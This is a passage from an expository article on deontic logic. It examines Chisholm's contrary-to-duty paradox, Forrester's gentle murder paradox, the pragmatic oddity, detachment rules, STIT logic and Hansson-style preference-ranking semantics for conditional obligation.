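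Law and morality need such obligations because most people sometimes neglect their duties, and what they do afterwards still matters. A legal code that prohibited theft but didn't specify what thieves owe their victims would be of little use to a court. Obligations to apologize or pay a fine are compensatory, because fulfilling them at least partly makes up for the violation. Other contrary-to-duty obligations only limit the damage, such as the obligation to at least open a window when smoking indoors against the rules.

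In SDL's ideal worlds, borrowers return every library book on time, so SDL has no obvious way to derive a duty to pay a late fine.

### Four sentences about Jones

The American philosopher Roderick Chisholm (1963), in *Contrary-to-Duty Imperatives and Deontic Logic*, turned this difficulty into a precise problem with four sentences:

1. It ought to be that Jones goes to help his neighbours.
2. It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming.
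3. If he does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
4. He does not go.

Sentence 1 states the primary obligation and sentence 3 the contrary-to-duty obligation. Sentence 2 is also conditional, but it applies when Jones does what he should. The story is ordinary. If Jones announces a visit and then stays at home, his neighbours will wait for him and may not look for other help.

Chisholm's paradox concerns cases in which Jones violates a duty, but the same sentences can also describe a case in which he does nothing wrong. Won (2021), in *Chisholm's Paradox Revisited*, imagines that Jones is out of town and that bad weather has stopped the trains. If helping was only the best thing he could have done, it is no longer true that he ought to go, and he violates nothing. But suppose he is a firefighter who has missed the last train. He still ought not to tell his neighbours that he is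 coming, but his duty to go has not lapsed, and he has violated it.

*Dyadic Deontic Detachment* (Loewer and Belzer 1983) sets two conditions for any translation of such a story into logic. The four formulas must be consistent, since the story plainly is. They must also be independent, meaning that none follows from the others, because each sentence adds something to the story.

### The contradiction

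Let g be "Jones goes" and t be "Jones tells his neighbours he is coming". The translation into SDL that stays closest to Chisholm's wording puts O outside the conditional in sentence 2 and inside it in sentence 3:

1. Og
2. O(g → t)
3. ¬g → O¬t
4. ¬g

The contradiction takes four more lines.

5. Og → Ot, from 2 by axiom K.
6. Ot, from 1 and 5.
7. O¬t, from 3 and 4.
8. ¬O¬t, from 6 by axiom D.

Lines 7 and 8 contradict each other. Line 6 is a duty inferred from another duty (deontic detachment), and line 7 is a duty inferred from a fact (factual detachment). Many proposed solutions disallow one of these inferences.

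On the possible-worlds interpretation, lines 1 and 2 together imply that Jones goes and tells his neighbours in every ideal world, while line 7 implies that he tells them in none. The contradiction arises because the duty not to tell them concerns worlds where Jones stays at home. Those worlds are not ideal, and SDL has no separate standard for them.

### The other translations

In SDL, a conditional obligation can be written as O(A → B) or A → OB, so the two conditional sentences in the story allow four possible translations. The other three are consistent but fail the independence test. Loewer and Belzer show this, as does Won. The last column of the table gives what each translation implies about telling the neighbours.

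| Sentence 2 | Sentence 3 | Problem | Duty about telling |
|---|---|---|---|
| O(g → t) | ¬g → O¬t | The set is inconsistent | Both Ot and O¬t |
| g → Ot | ¬g → O¬t | 2 follows from 4 | O¬t |
| O(g → t) | O(¬g → ¬t) | 3 follows from 1 | Ot |
| g → Ot | O(¬g → ¬t) | 2 follows from 4, and 3 follows from 1 | Neither |

Sentence 2 follows from sentence 4 because, in propositional logic, a conditional is true whenever its first part is false. Since Jones does not go, g → Ot is true whatever t is. For the same reason, "if Jones goes, he ought to insult his neighbours" is also true.

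On this translation, sentence 3 follows from sentence 1 by inheritance. The formula g → (¬g → ¬t) is a theorem of propositional logic, so Og implies O(¬g → ¬t). But g → (¬g → t) is also a theorem, so Og implies O(¬g → t) too. It therefore ought to be that if Jones stays at home he keeps quiet, and also that if he stays at home he announces his visit. Because the formula holds with either t or ¬t, it doesn't specify which Jones should do if he stays at home.

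Only the second row of the table gives the right answer about what Jones ought to do now, but it does so by making sentence 2 vacuous. The third row is worse, because it implies that Jones ought to tell his neighbours he is coming even though he is not.

Someone could defend SDL by insisting that Chisholm's sentences are inconsistent or redundant, even though they don't seem to be. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions this reply but finds no independent reason to believe it. I can't see one either, since people give each other instructions of this form all the time and have no trouble following them.

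### Dropping axiom D does not help

The contradiction depends on axiom D, which anyone who believes in moral dilemmas already rejects. Without D, lines 6 and 7 are consistent with each other, so Chisholm's problem can look like one more conflict of obligations.

But unlike someone who can save only one of two twins, Jones does not face a dilemma. Now that he is staying at home, he clearly ought not to telephone. A logic without D still implies both Ot and O¬t, so it wrongly represents him as facing a dilemma. If the logic keeps agglomeration and inheritance, deontic explosion follows, and Jones's failure to visit his neighbours makes everything obligatory.

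Goble's logic P, which gives up agglomeration as well, avoids both results. In P, Og and O(g → t) do not imply Ot, so no conflict about telling arises. But P avoids the conflict only by blocking this inference in every case, even when a dutiful Jones is about to set off and needs it to conclude that he should call first.

### Gentle murder

In 1984 James Forrester published a shorter paradox with only one conditional. Its premises are that Smith ought not to commit a certain murder, that if he does commit it, he ought to commit it gently, and that he does commit it. Let m be "Smith commits the murder" and n be "Smith commits the murder gently".

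1. O¬m
2. m → On
3. m
4. On, from 2 and 3.
5. Om, from 4 by inheritance, because n logically implies m.
6. ¬O¬m, from 5 by axiom D.

Line 6 contradicts line 1, and line 5 is alarming in itself because it makes the murder obligatory. The argument has no counterpart to Chisholm's second sentence or to the inference from one duty to another, so blocking that inference solves Chisholm's version of the problem but not Forrester's. Writing line 2 as O(m → n) restores consistency, but O¬m already implies this formula, along with the corresponding one for a brutal murder.

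Forrester's example also rules out a solution based on time. In many contrary-to-duty cases, the second duty comes later than the first. For example, you ought to return the book by Friday, and if you don't, you ought to pay from Saturday on. A logic that attaches dates to obligations can keep these duties apart. But Prakken and Sergot point out in *Dyadic Deontic Logic and Contrary-to-Duty Obligations* that Smith violates the first duty and fulfils the second at the same time. Chisholm's own example doesn't fit the pattern very well either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Bit More on Chisholm's Paradox*, Jones would most naturally telephone before leaving, so the duty about telling comes due before the duty to go or together with it.

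Other logicians have tried to separate the acts that someone ought to perform from the circumstances in which the duty applies. This does not help with Smith, because murdering and murdering gently are both acts. The problem also arises without acts. Prakken and Sergot describe a holiday cottage with the rules that there must be no fence, but if there is a fence, it must be white. Another of their examples, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells, has the same structure as Chisholm's: there ought to be no dogs; it ought to be that if there are no dogs, there are no warning signs; if there are dogs, there ought to be warning signs; and there are dogs.

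The step from line 4 to line 5 uses inheritance, which Ross's paradox had already put in doubt. Prakken and Sergot object to giving it up altogether, because someone who ought not to kill must be able to infer that he ought not to kill by strangling. Goble's restricted version, which applies only to unconflicted duties, is also unsatisfactory. If Smith's duty not to murder is unconflicted, it implies a duty not to murder gently, which conflicts with line 4. The restriction then blocks line 5, so Smith no longer has a duty to murder, but he now has conflicting duties about murdering gently.

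Another reply is that line 2 misstates what Smith ought to do. Given that there will be a murder, the only requirement is that it be gentle, which need not imply that the murder ought to happen. This may be the right reading of Forrester's sentence, but it doesn't help with Chisholm's example, because keeping quiet is not a way of staying at home.

### A breach is not an exception

Another way to restore consistency is to let the contrary-to-duty obligation override the primary one. The contrast between killing gently and killing the dog Fido already counted against this, and Prakken and Sergot use the cottage to show what would go wrong. Suppose the regulations have three parts:

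- There must be no fence.
- If there is a fence, it must be white.
- If the cottage is by the sea, there may be a fence.

The owner of a seaside cottage who puts up a fence does not violate the rule against fences, because another rule makes an exception for seaside cottages. An owner further inland who puts up a white fence complies with the rule that any fence must be white, but still violates the rule against fences and has to pay any fine for having one. A logic that treats the rule about white fences as another exception gives both owners the same status, and so wrongly implies that the inland owner owes no fine.

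Prakken and Sergot trace the problem to SDL's inability to rank non-ideal worlds. "If you kill, kill gently" ranks worlds with gentle killings above worlds with other killings. Such a ranking may need several levels. *Models of the Chisholm set* (2016) gives an example in which one ought to have no dog, ought to put up a sign if one has a dog, and ought to put up a fence if one has a dog but no sign. An owner with a dog and a sign has violated one obligation, and an owner with a dog, no sign and no fence has violated three. In SDL the two situations are equally non-ideal.

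### Keeping a promise and apologising for breaking it

Some ways of avoiding the contradiction lead to a stranger result. On Monday you promise a friend that you will help her on Friday, and you always see her on Saturdays. You ought to keep your promise. If you do not keep it, you ought to apologise on Saturday. In fact, you do not keep it. Let k be "you keep your promise" and a be "you apologise for not keeping it".

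1. Ok
2. ¬k → Oa
3. ¬k
4. Oa, from 2 and 3.
5. O(k ∧ a), from 1 and 4 by agglomeration.

So you ought to keep your promise and apologise for not keeping it, a conclusion called the *pragmatic oddity*. Dropping axiom D has no effect on it, because the proof does not use D and the conclusion does not contradict any of the premises. In SDL, line 5 means that in every ideal world people keep their promises and then apologise for having broken them. In the dog example, the corresponding conclusion is that there ought to be both no dogs and a sign warning people about them.

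Allowing agglomeration only for compatible duties, which kept some conflicts under control, does not stop this proof, because it is possible, though peculiar, to keep the promise and apologise anyway. The two duties can even come from sentences without an "if". Saint Croix and Thomason (2014), in *Chisholm's Paradox and Conditional Oughts*, start from "Jones ought to assist his neighbours" and add that he will not go, so he ought to tell them that he won't assist them. Agglomeration then makes it obligatory for Jones to assist them and tell them that he won't. They conclude that a better theory of conditionals cannot solve the whole problem by itself, and their argument seems to me hard to reject.

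Removing line 1 would also remove the oddity, but it would mean holding that you are no longer obliged to keep a promise once you are going to break it. It would then be unclear what you have to apologise for, and anyone could escape an obligation by deciding to ignore it. After Friday, when it is too late to help, there is a better case for saying that the duty has ended and left only a past violation. The rule against dogs, by contrast, still applies while the dog is there.

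More recently, Governatori, Colombo Tosatto and Rotolo, in *Avoiding pragmatic oddity*, require that any solution to the oddity be part of a general account of contrary-to-duty reasoning, and that a computer be able to carry out that reasoning in practice.

### Carmo and Jones's checklist

Chisholm's example is still a standard test. Égré, Rossi and Sprenger (2025), for instance, apply their new theory of "if" and "ought" to it. Passing the test takes more than avoiding a contradiction, as the redundant translations show. In 2002 José Carmo and Andrew Jones set out what an adequate solution has to do. *Automated Reasoning in Normative Detachment Structures with Ideal Conditions* (2018) gives eight of their requirements, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds the ninth:

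1. Consistency: the formulas for the four sentences do not contradict each other.
2. Independence: none of the formulas follows from the others.
3. Generality: the solution also works for examples that do not seem to involve time or action, such as the dogs and the warning signs.
4. Uniform conditionals: sentences 2 and 3 have the same kind of logical structure.
5. Actual obligations: one can derive what Jones ought to do as things stand, which is not to tell his neighbours that he is coming.
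6. Ideal obligations: one can derive what ought to happen if nobody violates anything, which is that Jones goes and tells them.
7. Violation: one can express the fact that Jones has violated his obligation to go.
8. No pragmatic oddity: it does not follow that Jones ought to go without telling them, or that you ought to keep your promise and apologise for breaking it.
9. Separate translation: the logical form of each sentence does not depend on the form of the others.

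The demand for uniform conditionals is the easiest to question, since Chisholm phrased his two conditionals differently. *Models of the Chisholm set* explains that Carmo and Jones make this demand because the form of a sentence would otherwise depend on which duties people happen to have. For example, "If he does not go, he ought not to tell them" would need one formula where going is a duty and another where it is not. English usage also gives the demand some support. Saint Croix and Thomason find Chisholm's phrasing stilted, and see very little evidence that "ought" in ordinary speech ever governs a whole conditional, as it appears to in sentence 2.

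The distinction between actual and ideal obligations is more controversial. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy includes the objection that "ought" has only one meaning here, but applies to different acts at different times. You ought to keep your promise while you still can, and you ought to apologise once it is settled that you won't. This objection is convincing for promises but less helpful for the dog example, where both rules apply at once.

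Carmo and Jones built a logic to satisfy their list of requirements. However, *Classification and deontic explosion for contrary-to-duty obligations* (2026) shows that under a strong version of the logic's axioms, almost the only possible obligation is to avoid a single bad world.

The list also shows why small repairs to SDL fail. When Jones stays at home, Og must still hold for him to be violating his obligation, and O¬t must hold for him to have the right actual obligation. Agglomeration then gives O(g ∧ ¬t), meaning that he ought to go without telling them. This result is the pragmatic oddity. A logic that satisfies the whole list therefore has to restrict agglomeration or use more than one kind of "ought". Attaching dates to obligations is not enough, because the list includes timeless examples.

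## When a conditional obligation becomes an actual one

Chisholm's story gives Jones two conditional duties, and he has to work out which of them applies to him. Logicians call this step detachment, because it separates a duty from its condition. Let O(B|A) stand for the conditional obligation that B, given A, leaving open for now whether it consists of O and an ordinary "if". There are two rules for detaching a duty:

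- *Factual detachment*: from O(B|A) and A, infer OB.
- *Deontic detachment*: from O(B|A) and OA, infer OB.

Jones ought to go, so deontic detachment gives him a duty to tell his neighbours he is coming. But he stays at home, so factual detachment gives him a duty not to tell them. A logic with axiom D therefore cannot include both rules without restriction.

SDL has two ways to write a conditional duty. A → OB allows only factual detachment, and O(A → B) allows only deontic detachment. Replacing both with O(B|A) still leaves a choice between the two rules. Loewer and Belzer compare a system by David Lewis, which has only deontic detachment, with one by Azizah al-Hibri, which has only factual detachment.

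### The case for each rule

A conditional duty seems pointless if no actual duty follows when its condition is met. Saint Croix and Thomason illustrate this with a card game. Two cards lie in front of Jones, exactly one is a face card, and he wins money if he chooses it. The sentence "If the left card is a queen, Jones should choose it" is therefore true. Once we learn that the left card is a queen, it would be strange not to conclude that Jones should choose it.

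The argument for deontic detachment is that breaking one duty does not release people from another that depends on it. If Jones must go, and must tell his neighbours if he goes, then he must tell them. On this view, staying at home cancels neither duty. The rule is also useful for combining regulations. If employees ought to work on weekdays that are not holidays, and ought to be paid for every day they work, then they ought to be paid for those weekdays.

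Each side also has a good objection to the other. Suppose Smith is going to commit a murder next week. Factual detachment gives him a duty to commit it gently, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that he can still avoid killing anyone. Without factual detachment, a rule about what to do after a breach never gives anyone an actual duty. Most later proposals therefore keep some form of factual detachment but try to stop it from applying too widely.

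### Reading "if" as a counterfactual

In 1973 Peter Mott proposed to read the conditionals in such stories as counterfactuals. "If A were the case, B would be the case", written A □→ B, is true when B holds in the worlds most similar to ours in which A holds. Let k be "you keep your promise to help on Friday" and a be "you apologise on Saturday". The story becomes:

1. Ok
2. k □→ O¬a
3. ¬k □→ Oa
4. ¬k

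A false condition no longer automatically makes a conditional true, so sentence 2 does not follow from sentence 4. Factual detachment still works, because if you break the promise, the most similar world in which you break it is the actual one. Deontic detachment fails, because a duty to keep the promise does not mean you keep it. The only conclusion about apologising is that you ought to.

James Tomberlin objected that the second sentence in Chisholm's story begins "It ought to be that if", so its formula should be O(k □→ ¬a). The contradiction then returns, because you keep your promise in every ideal world, so by this formula you apologise in none of them, but sentences 3 and 4 require you to apologise in all of them. Tomberlin preferred this formula as the stronger reading. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that this formula does not logically imply the other one, and that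 when only one of two reasonable readings makes a plainly consistent story consistent, we should choose that one. This reply seems right, especially since there is so little evidence in ordinary English of an "ought" that governs a whole conditional.

Mott's reading has more serious problems. Ok and Oa are both true, so agglomeration produces the pragmatic oddity. The duty to apologise also arises too early. If it is already true on Monday that you will fail to help on Friday, then you ought to apologise on Monday, even though you can still keep your promise and would then have nothing to apologise for.

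### Waiting until the condition is settled

Patricia Greenspan concluded that the truth of its condition is not enough to make a conditional obligation an actual one. DeCew (1978), in *The Problem of Conditional Obligation*, explains her view with a parking ticket. Suppose you will get a ticket next month, and if you get one, you ought to pay a fine. It does not follow that you ought to pay a fine now, when you may have a duty to avoid getting the ticket. In Greenspan's version of factual detachment, the condition must be *settled*, meaning that the agent can no longer prevent it. Silk, in *Why 'Ought' Detaches*, calls inferences of this kind "unalterability detachment". Greenspan also held that a duty is in force only while the agent can still either fulfil it or fail to.

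Applied to the promise, these principles give different duties on different days:

| Time | Is the breach settled? | Duty about helping | Duty about apologising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, when you promise | No | Help on Friday | Do not apologise on Saturday |
| Wednesday, when you decide not to help | No | Help on Friday | Do not apologise on Saturday |
| Friday night, after you have failed to help | Yes | None, because it is too late | Apologise on Saturday |

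The duty not to apologise comes from deontic detachment, and the duty to apologise comes from factual detachment. They do not contradict each other because they are in force at different times. The pragmatic oddity also disappears, since you never have a duty to help and a duty to apologise at the same time.

A condition can be settled before it comes about. In one of DeCew's examples, Jones ought to close his windows on Tuesday morning if it rains that afternoon. If nothing he can do on Monday will prevent the rain, he can already conclude that he ought to close them.

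Chisholm's own example is harder. Suppose Jones is due at his neighbours' house at three o'clock. DeCew argues that the duty not to tell them he is coming never arises, because until three Jones can still go, and after three it is too late to tell them. A defender of Greenspan could answer that Jones may become unable to go before three. If the last train leaves at one, then between one and three he can telephone but cannot go, so he ought not to say that he is coming. But if he is at home with the car outside, the objection stands.

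DeCew also objects that Greenspan kept the formula O(A → B) for conditional duties. As in SDL, Jones's duty to go then implies opposite duties about what to do if he stays at home, at least while all the acts are still open to him.

Loewer and Belzer avoid this by ranking histories, which are complete courses of events. As time passes, acts and other events rule out some of the better histories. At each moment, the actual obligation is to bring about one of the best histories that remain. On Monday, in the best histories, you help your friend and have nothing to apologise for. By Friday night, only histories with a broken promise remain, and the best of these include an apology. The same ranking explains both duties and why the second replaces the first.

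Even a settled condition may not be enough, because other facts can matter. Loewer and Belzer use the American case *Riggs v. Palmer*, in which a man had left money to his grandson, Elmer Palmer, in a valid will. The will was a reason for Palmer to inherit, but he had murdered his grandfather, and the court decided that he should not. They therefore require the condition to be *ethically sufficient*: once A is settled and B is still possible, no further fact affects whether B is obligatory or forbidden. If A is ethically sufficient for B, and B is possible, then O(B|A) yields an actual duty in two cases:

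- A is settled at that moment (restricted factual detachment).
- A is obligatory at that moment (restricted deontic detachment).

This keeps the attractive features of both rules, but whether a condition is ethically sufficient is a question of values, so a court cannot determine from the logic alone that the murder matters.

The system also has the strange consequence that anything settled is obligatory, because it is true in every remaining history. If you broke your promise to help on Friday, then on Saturday it ought to be the case that you broke it. Loewer and Belzer accept this for the "ought" of deliberation, which compares only the options still open. They add another "ought" for passing judgment, based on the options available earlier, and in that sense you ought to have helped.

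*Conditional Obligation* (1983), a Toronto dissertation, rejected both Mott's unrestricted rule and Greenspan's temporal one. It made detachment depend on both the truth and the normative status of the parts of a conditional duty.

### Choices open to an agent

Under Loewer and Belzer's rule, an agent ought to bring about one of the best remaining histories, but the agent may not be able to choose which history happens. Logics of "seeing to it that", or STIT logics, represent this limit. A STIT model is a tree of moments, with many histories passing through each moment. The agent's choices at a moment divide these histories into groups. The agent can choose a group, but chance or other people may determine which history in it comes about. The agent *sees to it that* A if A is true in every history in the chosen group.

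Pigozzi and van der Torre (2017), in *Multiagent Deontic Logic and its Challenges from a Normative Systems Perspective*, show why this matters with an example from John Horty. Someone with five dollars can keep them or gamble, and gambling will leave her with either ten dollars or nothing. The best history is the one where she gambles and wins, so Loewer and Belzer's rule implies that she ought to gamble, whatever the odds. Horty instead compares choices. One choice is better than another if all its possible histories are at least as good as all those of the other, and the reverse is not true. Neither choice is better here, so she has no duty to gamble and no duty to refrain.

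Paul Bartha applied STIT logic to contrary-to-duty cases. His system applies Anderson's definition of obligation to an agent's choices, so you are obliged to see to it that A if it is settled that there will be wrongdoing unless you do. The four sentences about the promise are consistent in Bartha's logic, but consistency alone proves little, since three of the four SDL translations of Chisholm's story are consistent too.

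STIT logic also has trouble with duties that belong to no particular agent. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a car: its doors ought to be closed, and if they are not, a warning light ought to come on. One could treat the warning system as an agent with obligations, or deny that "the light ought to come on" means anything, but neither reply is very convincing. Pigozzi and van der Torre warn that mentioning times or several agents can distract from the main problem. If one person ought to do something and another ought to punish a failure to do it, the apparent contradiction may disappear only because the duties belong to different people.

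### What a speaker takes as given

According to Saint Croix and Thomason, Chisholm's paradox has no single solution because it combines several problems. One of these does not involve "if" at all. In another version of their card game, Jones chooses twice between a queen and a two, with these payoffs:

| First choice | Second choice | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Queen | Queen | $500 |
| Queen | Two | $0 |
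| Two | Queen | $250 |
| Two | Two | $350 |

Jones ought to choose the queen first. But if we add that he will not, then he ought to choose the two in the second round, since $350 is better than $250. Saint Croix and Thomason explain this by making "ought" depend on a *context*, the set of options that the speakers treat as open. When someone says "he will not choose the queen", the options in which he chooses it drop out of the context. The first "ought" is based on all the options and the second only on those that remain, so we cannot simply combine them by agglomeration.

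On a simple counterfactual reading of "if", the sentence "If Jones does not go, he ought not to tell his neighbours he is coming" can be false. In the most similar world where he stays at home, he still ought to go, and in the best options there he goes and tells them. Saint Croix and Thomason therefore let the "if" clause narrow the context, so that only options in which he stays at home count. This makes factual detachment invalid within a fixed context. It still works after someone has asserted the condition and the listeners have accepted it, and people normally use it in that situation.

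Standing rules raise a further problem. Jones thinks that he ought to pay the carpet cleaner's bill if he has received it, but that he ought not to pay if the carpet is still dirty. If both statements are strict conditionals about his present situation, he can infer that he ought to pay because he has received the bill, and then that the carpet is clean because he ought to pay. Saint Croix and Thomason suggest treating standing rules as generic statements, which allow exceptions. They find a place for deontic detachment in reasoning about general rules, such as those on work and pay.

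### Timeless rules and changes of mind

The cottage rules about dogs and warning signs are difficult for any solution based on time. The dog's presence now is settled, because nobody can change the present, so there ought to be a sign. But if the rule against dogs is still in force, deontic detachment implies that there ought to be no sign. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy proves that the set is inconsistent in many temporal systems. A logic that ends duties once it is too late to fulfil them avoids this contradiction, but only by giving up the present duty to have no dog.

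A defender can say that the owner ought to remove the dog within the hour and display a sign until then. That is good advice, but the rules forbid having the dog there now. Loewer and Belzer's backward-looking "ought" could express a violation by someone who brought the dog last week, but it applies only if the owner could have avoided having the dog at some earlier time, and the rules do not specify one.

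Carmo and Jones handle the dog example by distinguishing what is fixed given the agent's decisions from what is fixed whatever the agent decides. If the owner has decided to keep the dog, its presence is fixed in the first, weaker sense. This is enough to give the owner an actual obligation to put up a sign, while the ideal obligation to have neither a dog nor a sign remains.

The same distinction causes trouble in the promise example. On Wednesday you decide not to help your friend, so on Carmo and Jones's account your actual obligation is already to apologise, and keeping the promise is only an ideal obligation. They can still say that you will violate the ideal obligation. But the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks which of the two should guide you. You cannot follow both, and if only the actual one counts, you have escaped the duty to help by deciding not to. Greenspan's condition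 gives a better answer here, because you can still change your mind until Friday.

Saint Croix and Thomason's account can fit both cases. If we take the dog as given, there ought to be a sign, and if we do not, there ought to be no dog. Likewise, a friend who hears on Wednesday that you won't help can say you ought to apologise, or remind you that you could still go. But the account does not determine whether you, when deciding what to do, may treat your own refusal to help as given.

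## Conditional obligation as a ranking of possible worlds

SDL sorts worlds into ideal ones and the rest, so it cannot compare two situations in which someone has already done wrong. In 1969 the Swedish philosopher Bengt Hansson replaced this two-way division with a ranking, in which worlds can be best, second best, third best and so on. Conditional obligation then becomes a basic notion with its own rule, instead of a combination of O and "if":

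O(B|A) is true when B holds in all the best worlds in which A holds.

The American philosopher David Lewis developed the same idea, which he explains with a robbery in a 1974 article reprinted in *Papers in ethics and social philosophy* (Lewis, 2000). It ought not to be that thieves rob you, so it ought not to be that they rob you and someone then helps you. But given that they have robbed you, someone ought to help you. The robbery rules out the best worlds, and in the best of the remaining worlds you get help. This also deals with the Good Samaritan paradox, because a duty to help given a robbery does not imply that the robbery ought to happen.

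Formally, a model has a set of worlds and a relation "at least as good as" between them. One world is better than another if it is at least as good and the reverse is not true. P(B|A), "B is permitted given A", is short for ¬O(¬B|A), so it is true when B holds in at least one of the best A-worlds. An unconditional obligation OA has a logical truth as its condition, so it is true when A holds in the best worlds overall. Lewis deliberately left open where the ranking comes from and what could justify it.

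### Jones in four worlds

Parent (2021), in *Preference Semantics for Hansson-type Dyadic Deontic Logic*, models Chisholm's story with four worlds, one for each combination of going and telling. One suitable ranking is this:

| Rank | World | Does Jones go? | Does he tell his neighbours? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | w1 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | w2 | Yes | No |
| 3 | w3 | No | No |
| 4 (worst) | w4 | No | Yes |

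Chisholm's four sentences become Og, O(t|g), O(¬t|¬g) and ¬g.

- Og is true because Jones goes in w1, the best world overall.
- O(t|g) is true because Jones goes in w1 and w2, and in the better of these, w1, he tells his neighbours.
- O(¬t|¬g) is true because Jones stays at home in w3 and w4, and in the better of these, w3, he does not tell them.
- ¬g is true if the actual world is w3 or w4.

All four sentences are therefore true together at w3 and at w4, which makes them consistent. They are also independent, because each can be false while the other three are true. Swapping w1 and w2 in the ranking makes only the second false, swapping w3 and w4 makes only the third false, and moving w3 to the top makes only the first false. Taking w1 as the actual world makes only the fourth false. The ranking translation is thus both consistent and independent, which no translation into SDL was, and it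 also gives the two conditional sentences the same form.

A ranking handles Forrester's murder case just as easily. It puts worlds without the murder first, worlds with a gentle murder second and worlds with a brutal one last. Smith then ought not to commit the murder, and given that he does, he ought to commit it gently. From this conditional obligation, inheritance yields only O(m|m), "given that Smith commits the murder, he ought to commit it".

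O(A|A) sounds dreadful, and logicians have argued a good deal about whether it should be a theorem. It is a theorem here because the best A-worlds are trivially A-worlds. If "given A" only restricts attention to worlds where A holds, the formula is harmless, but it is then hard to read as a statement of anyone's duty.

### Two inferences that fail

No contradiction arises, because factual detachment fails. At w3 Jones stays at home and O(¬t|¬g) is true, but O¬t is false, since in the best world overall he tells his neighbours. Deontic detachment is still valid. If A holds in all the best worlds, these worlds are among the best A-worlds, so whatever is obligatory given A is true in them.

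Ot is therefore true at w3. Jones has stayed at home and kept quiet, which is the best he can do short of going, but by the formula for a violation he has broken a duty to tell his neighbours as well as a duty to go. A defender can answer that O without a condition describes only the best worlds, and that advice for Jones should rest on what is obligatory given that he stays at home. This seems reasonable, but, as with Saint Croix and Thomason's contexts, someone must still decide which facts to take as given.

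The other inference that fails is *strengthening of the antecedent*, the step from O(B|A) to O(B|A ∧ C). If it were valid, Jones's unconditional duty to tell would imply a duty to tell given that he stays at home, contradicting the third sentence. The inference should fail in other cases too. One ought not to kill Fido, but it does not follow that one ought not to kill him given that he is attacking a child. Parent explains that logicians who want conditional obligations to allow exceptions expect both factual detachment and strengthening to fail.

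However, a single ranking does not distinguish an exception from a violation. Suppose the best worlds are those where Fido attacks nobody and lives, and the best worlds with an attack are those where someone kills him. In such a world with an attack, "one ought not to kill Fido" is true and someone has killed him, so the same formulas hold as in a violation. *Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics (Extended Version)* (2026) therefore ranks worlds separately by how normal and how good they are, and disregards abnormal worlds when assessing an obligation.

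Strengthening the condition of an obligation sometimes seems safe even with one ranking. A driver ought to return a borrowed car by noon and may charge the battery first. If she charges it, she surely still ought to return the car by noon. Under the principle of *rational monotony*, an obligation given A still holds when anything permitted given A is added to the condition. Whether this principle is valid depends on the properties of the ranking.

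### When no world is best

Suppose a donor has unlimited wealth, and every extra pound she gives to charity makes the world better. Whatever she gives, she could have given more, so no world is best. Hansson's rule then makes everything obligatory, including giving nothing, because there is no best world in which anything fails to hold. This is deontic explosion without any conflict between the donor's original duties.

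The *limit assumption* excludes such cases by requiring that there be best A-worlds whenever A is possible. Lewis rejected it and instead counted O(B|A) as true if some world with both A and B is better than every world with A but without B. Under this rule, the donor ought to give more than one pound, more than two, and so on for every number, but she has no duty to give nothing.

Lewis's rule also has a drawback. The donor can fulfil any finite number of these duties but not all of them, because no amount is greater than every number. As Lewis put it, if a ranking meets the limit assumption, the full story of how things ought to be is a possible story. Without the assumption, infinitely many obligations can conflict as a whole even though any two of them are compatible.

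Lewis stipulated that nothing ought to be the case given something impossible, such as 0 = 1, whereas Hansson had stipulated that everything ought to be. The choice matters little, since Lewis showed that each version of the operator can be defined in terms of the other.

The limit assumption can fail with only three worlds if the first is better than the second, the second better than the third, and the third better than the first. Majority votes can produce such a cycle, as in Condorcet's voting paradox, which makes this case more plausible. One remedy is to count all the worlds in a cycle as equally good.

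Worlds that are not comparable cause a different problem, because "best" can then mean two things. Parent and Benzmüller (2023), in *Conditional normative reasoning as a fragment of HOL*, call an A-world *maximal* if no A-world is better, and *optimal* if it is at least as good as every A-world. The two notions coincide if all worlds are comparable, but they come apart in the three-world ranking for Sartre's student. Because the worlds where he joins and where he stays are not comparable, both are maximal and neither is optimal. The same ranking therefore gives three different answers:

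| Rule for "ought" | What the student ought to do |
|---|---|
| True in all maximal worlds | Join or stay, with either one permitted |
| True in all optimal worlds | Everything, because no world is optimal |
| Lewis's rule | Join, and also stay |

The first answer is the disjunctive reply to moral dilemmas. The last answer is the dilemma itself, which is also the result in Goble's logic P, where Lewis's rule is used. Someone who believes in dilemmas therefore needs Lewis's rule as well as incomparable worlds.

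### Åqvist's systems

Lennart Åqvist turned Hansson's approach into three axiom systems, E, F and G, each stronger than the one before. Parent added F+(CM), which lies between F and G in strength. In the table, the limit assumption and its stronger form use the same notion of "best" as the rule for obligation.

| System | What it adds to the previous system | What the ranking must be like |
|---|---|---|
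| E | The basic principles | Any relation at all |
| F | Nothing is both obligatory and forbidden given a possible condition | The limit assumption holds |
| F+(CM) | Fulfilling one obligation leaves the others under the same condition in force | Every A-world is either best or worse than a best one |
| G | Rational monotony | The limit assumption holds and the ranking is transitive; if "best" means maximal, all worlds must also be comparable |

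The basic principles of E include agglomeration and inheritance under a fixed condition, O(A|A), and the step from O(C|A ∧ B) to O(B → C|A). *Dyadic obligations* (2024) calls E the weakest known logic of this kind and uses a proof method for E to explain a contrary-to-duty paradox formally. E allows conflicting obligations given A, but any such conflict makes everything obligatory given A. E therefore handles moral dilemmas no better than SDL without axiom D. F rules out these conflicts for every possible condition.

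The requirement for F+(CM) is stronger than the limit assumption if "best" means maximal. If we add to the donor's endless series of better worlds one world that is not comparable with any of them, the added world is maximal, so the limit assumption can hold. But no world in the series is maximal or worse than a maximal one, so the requirement fails.

### Which properties of the ranking matter

Parent proved that several assumptions about the ranking add nothing to the logic. Requiring every world to be at least as good as itself does not change which formulas are valid. Neither does requiring all worlds to be comparable, unless the ranking is also transitive and "best" means maximal.

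The effect of transitivity depends on the notion of "best". If it means optimal, adding transitivity to the limit assumption produces G, with rational monotony. If it means maximal, transitivity has no effect by itself, and an example shows why. A graduate has three job offers:

- a well-paid teaching job in Lyon,
- a badly paid teaching job in Paris,
- a well-paid job as a musician in Paris.

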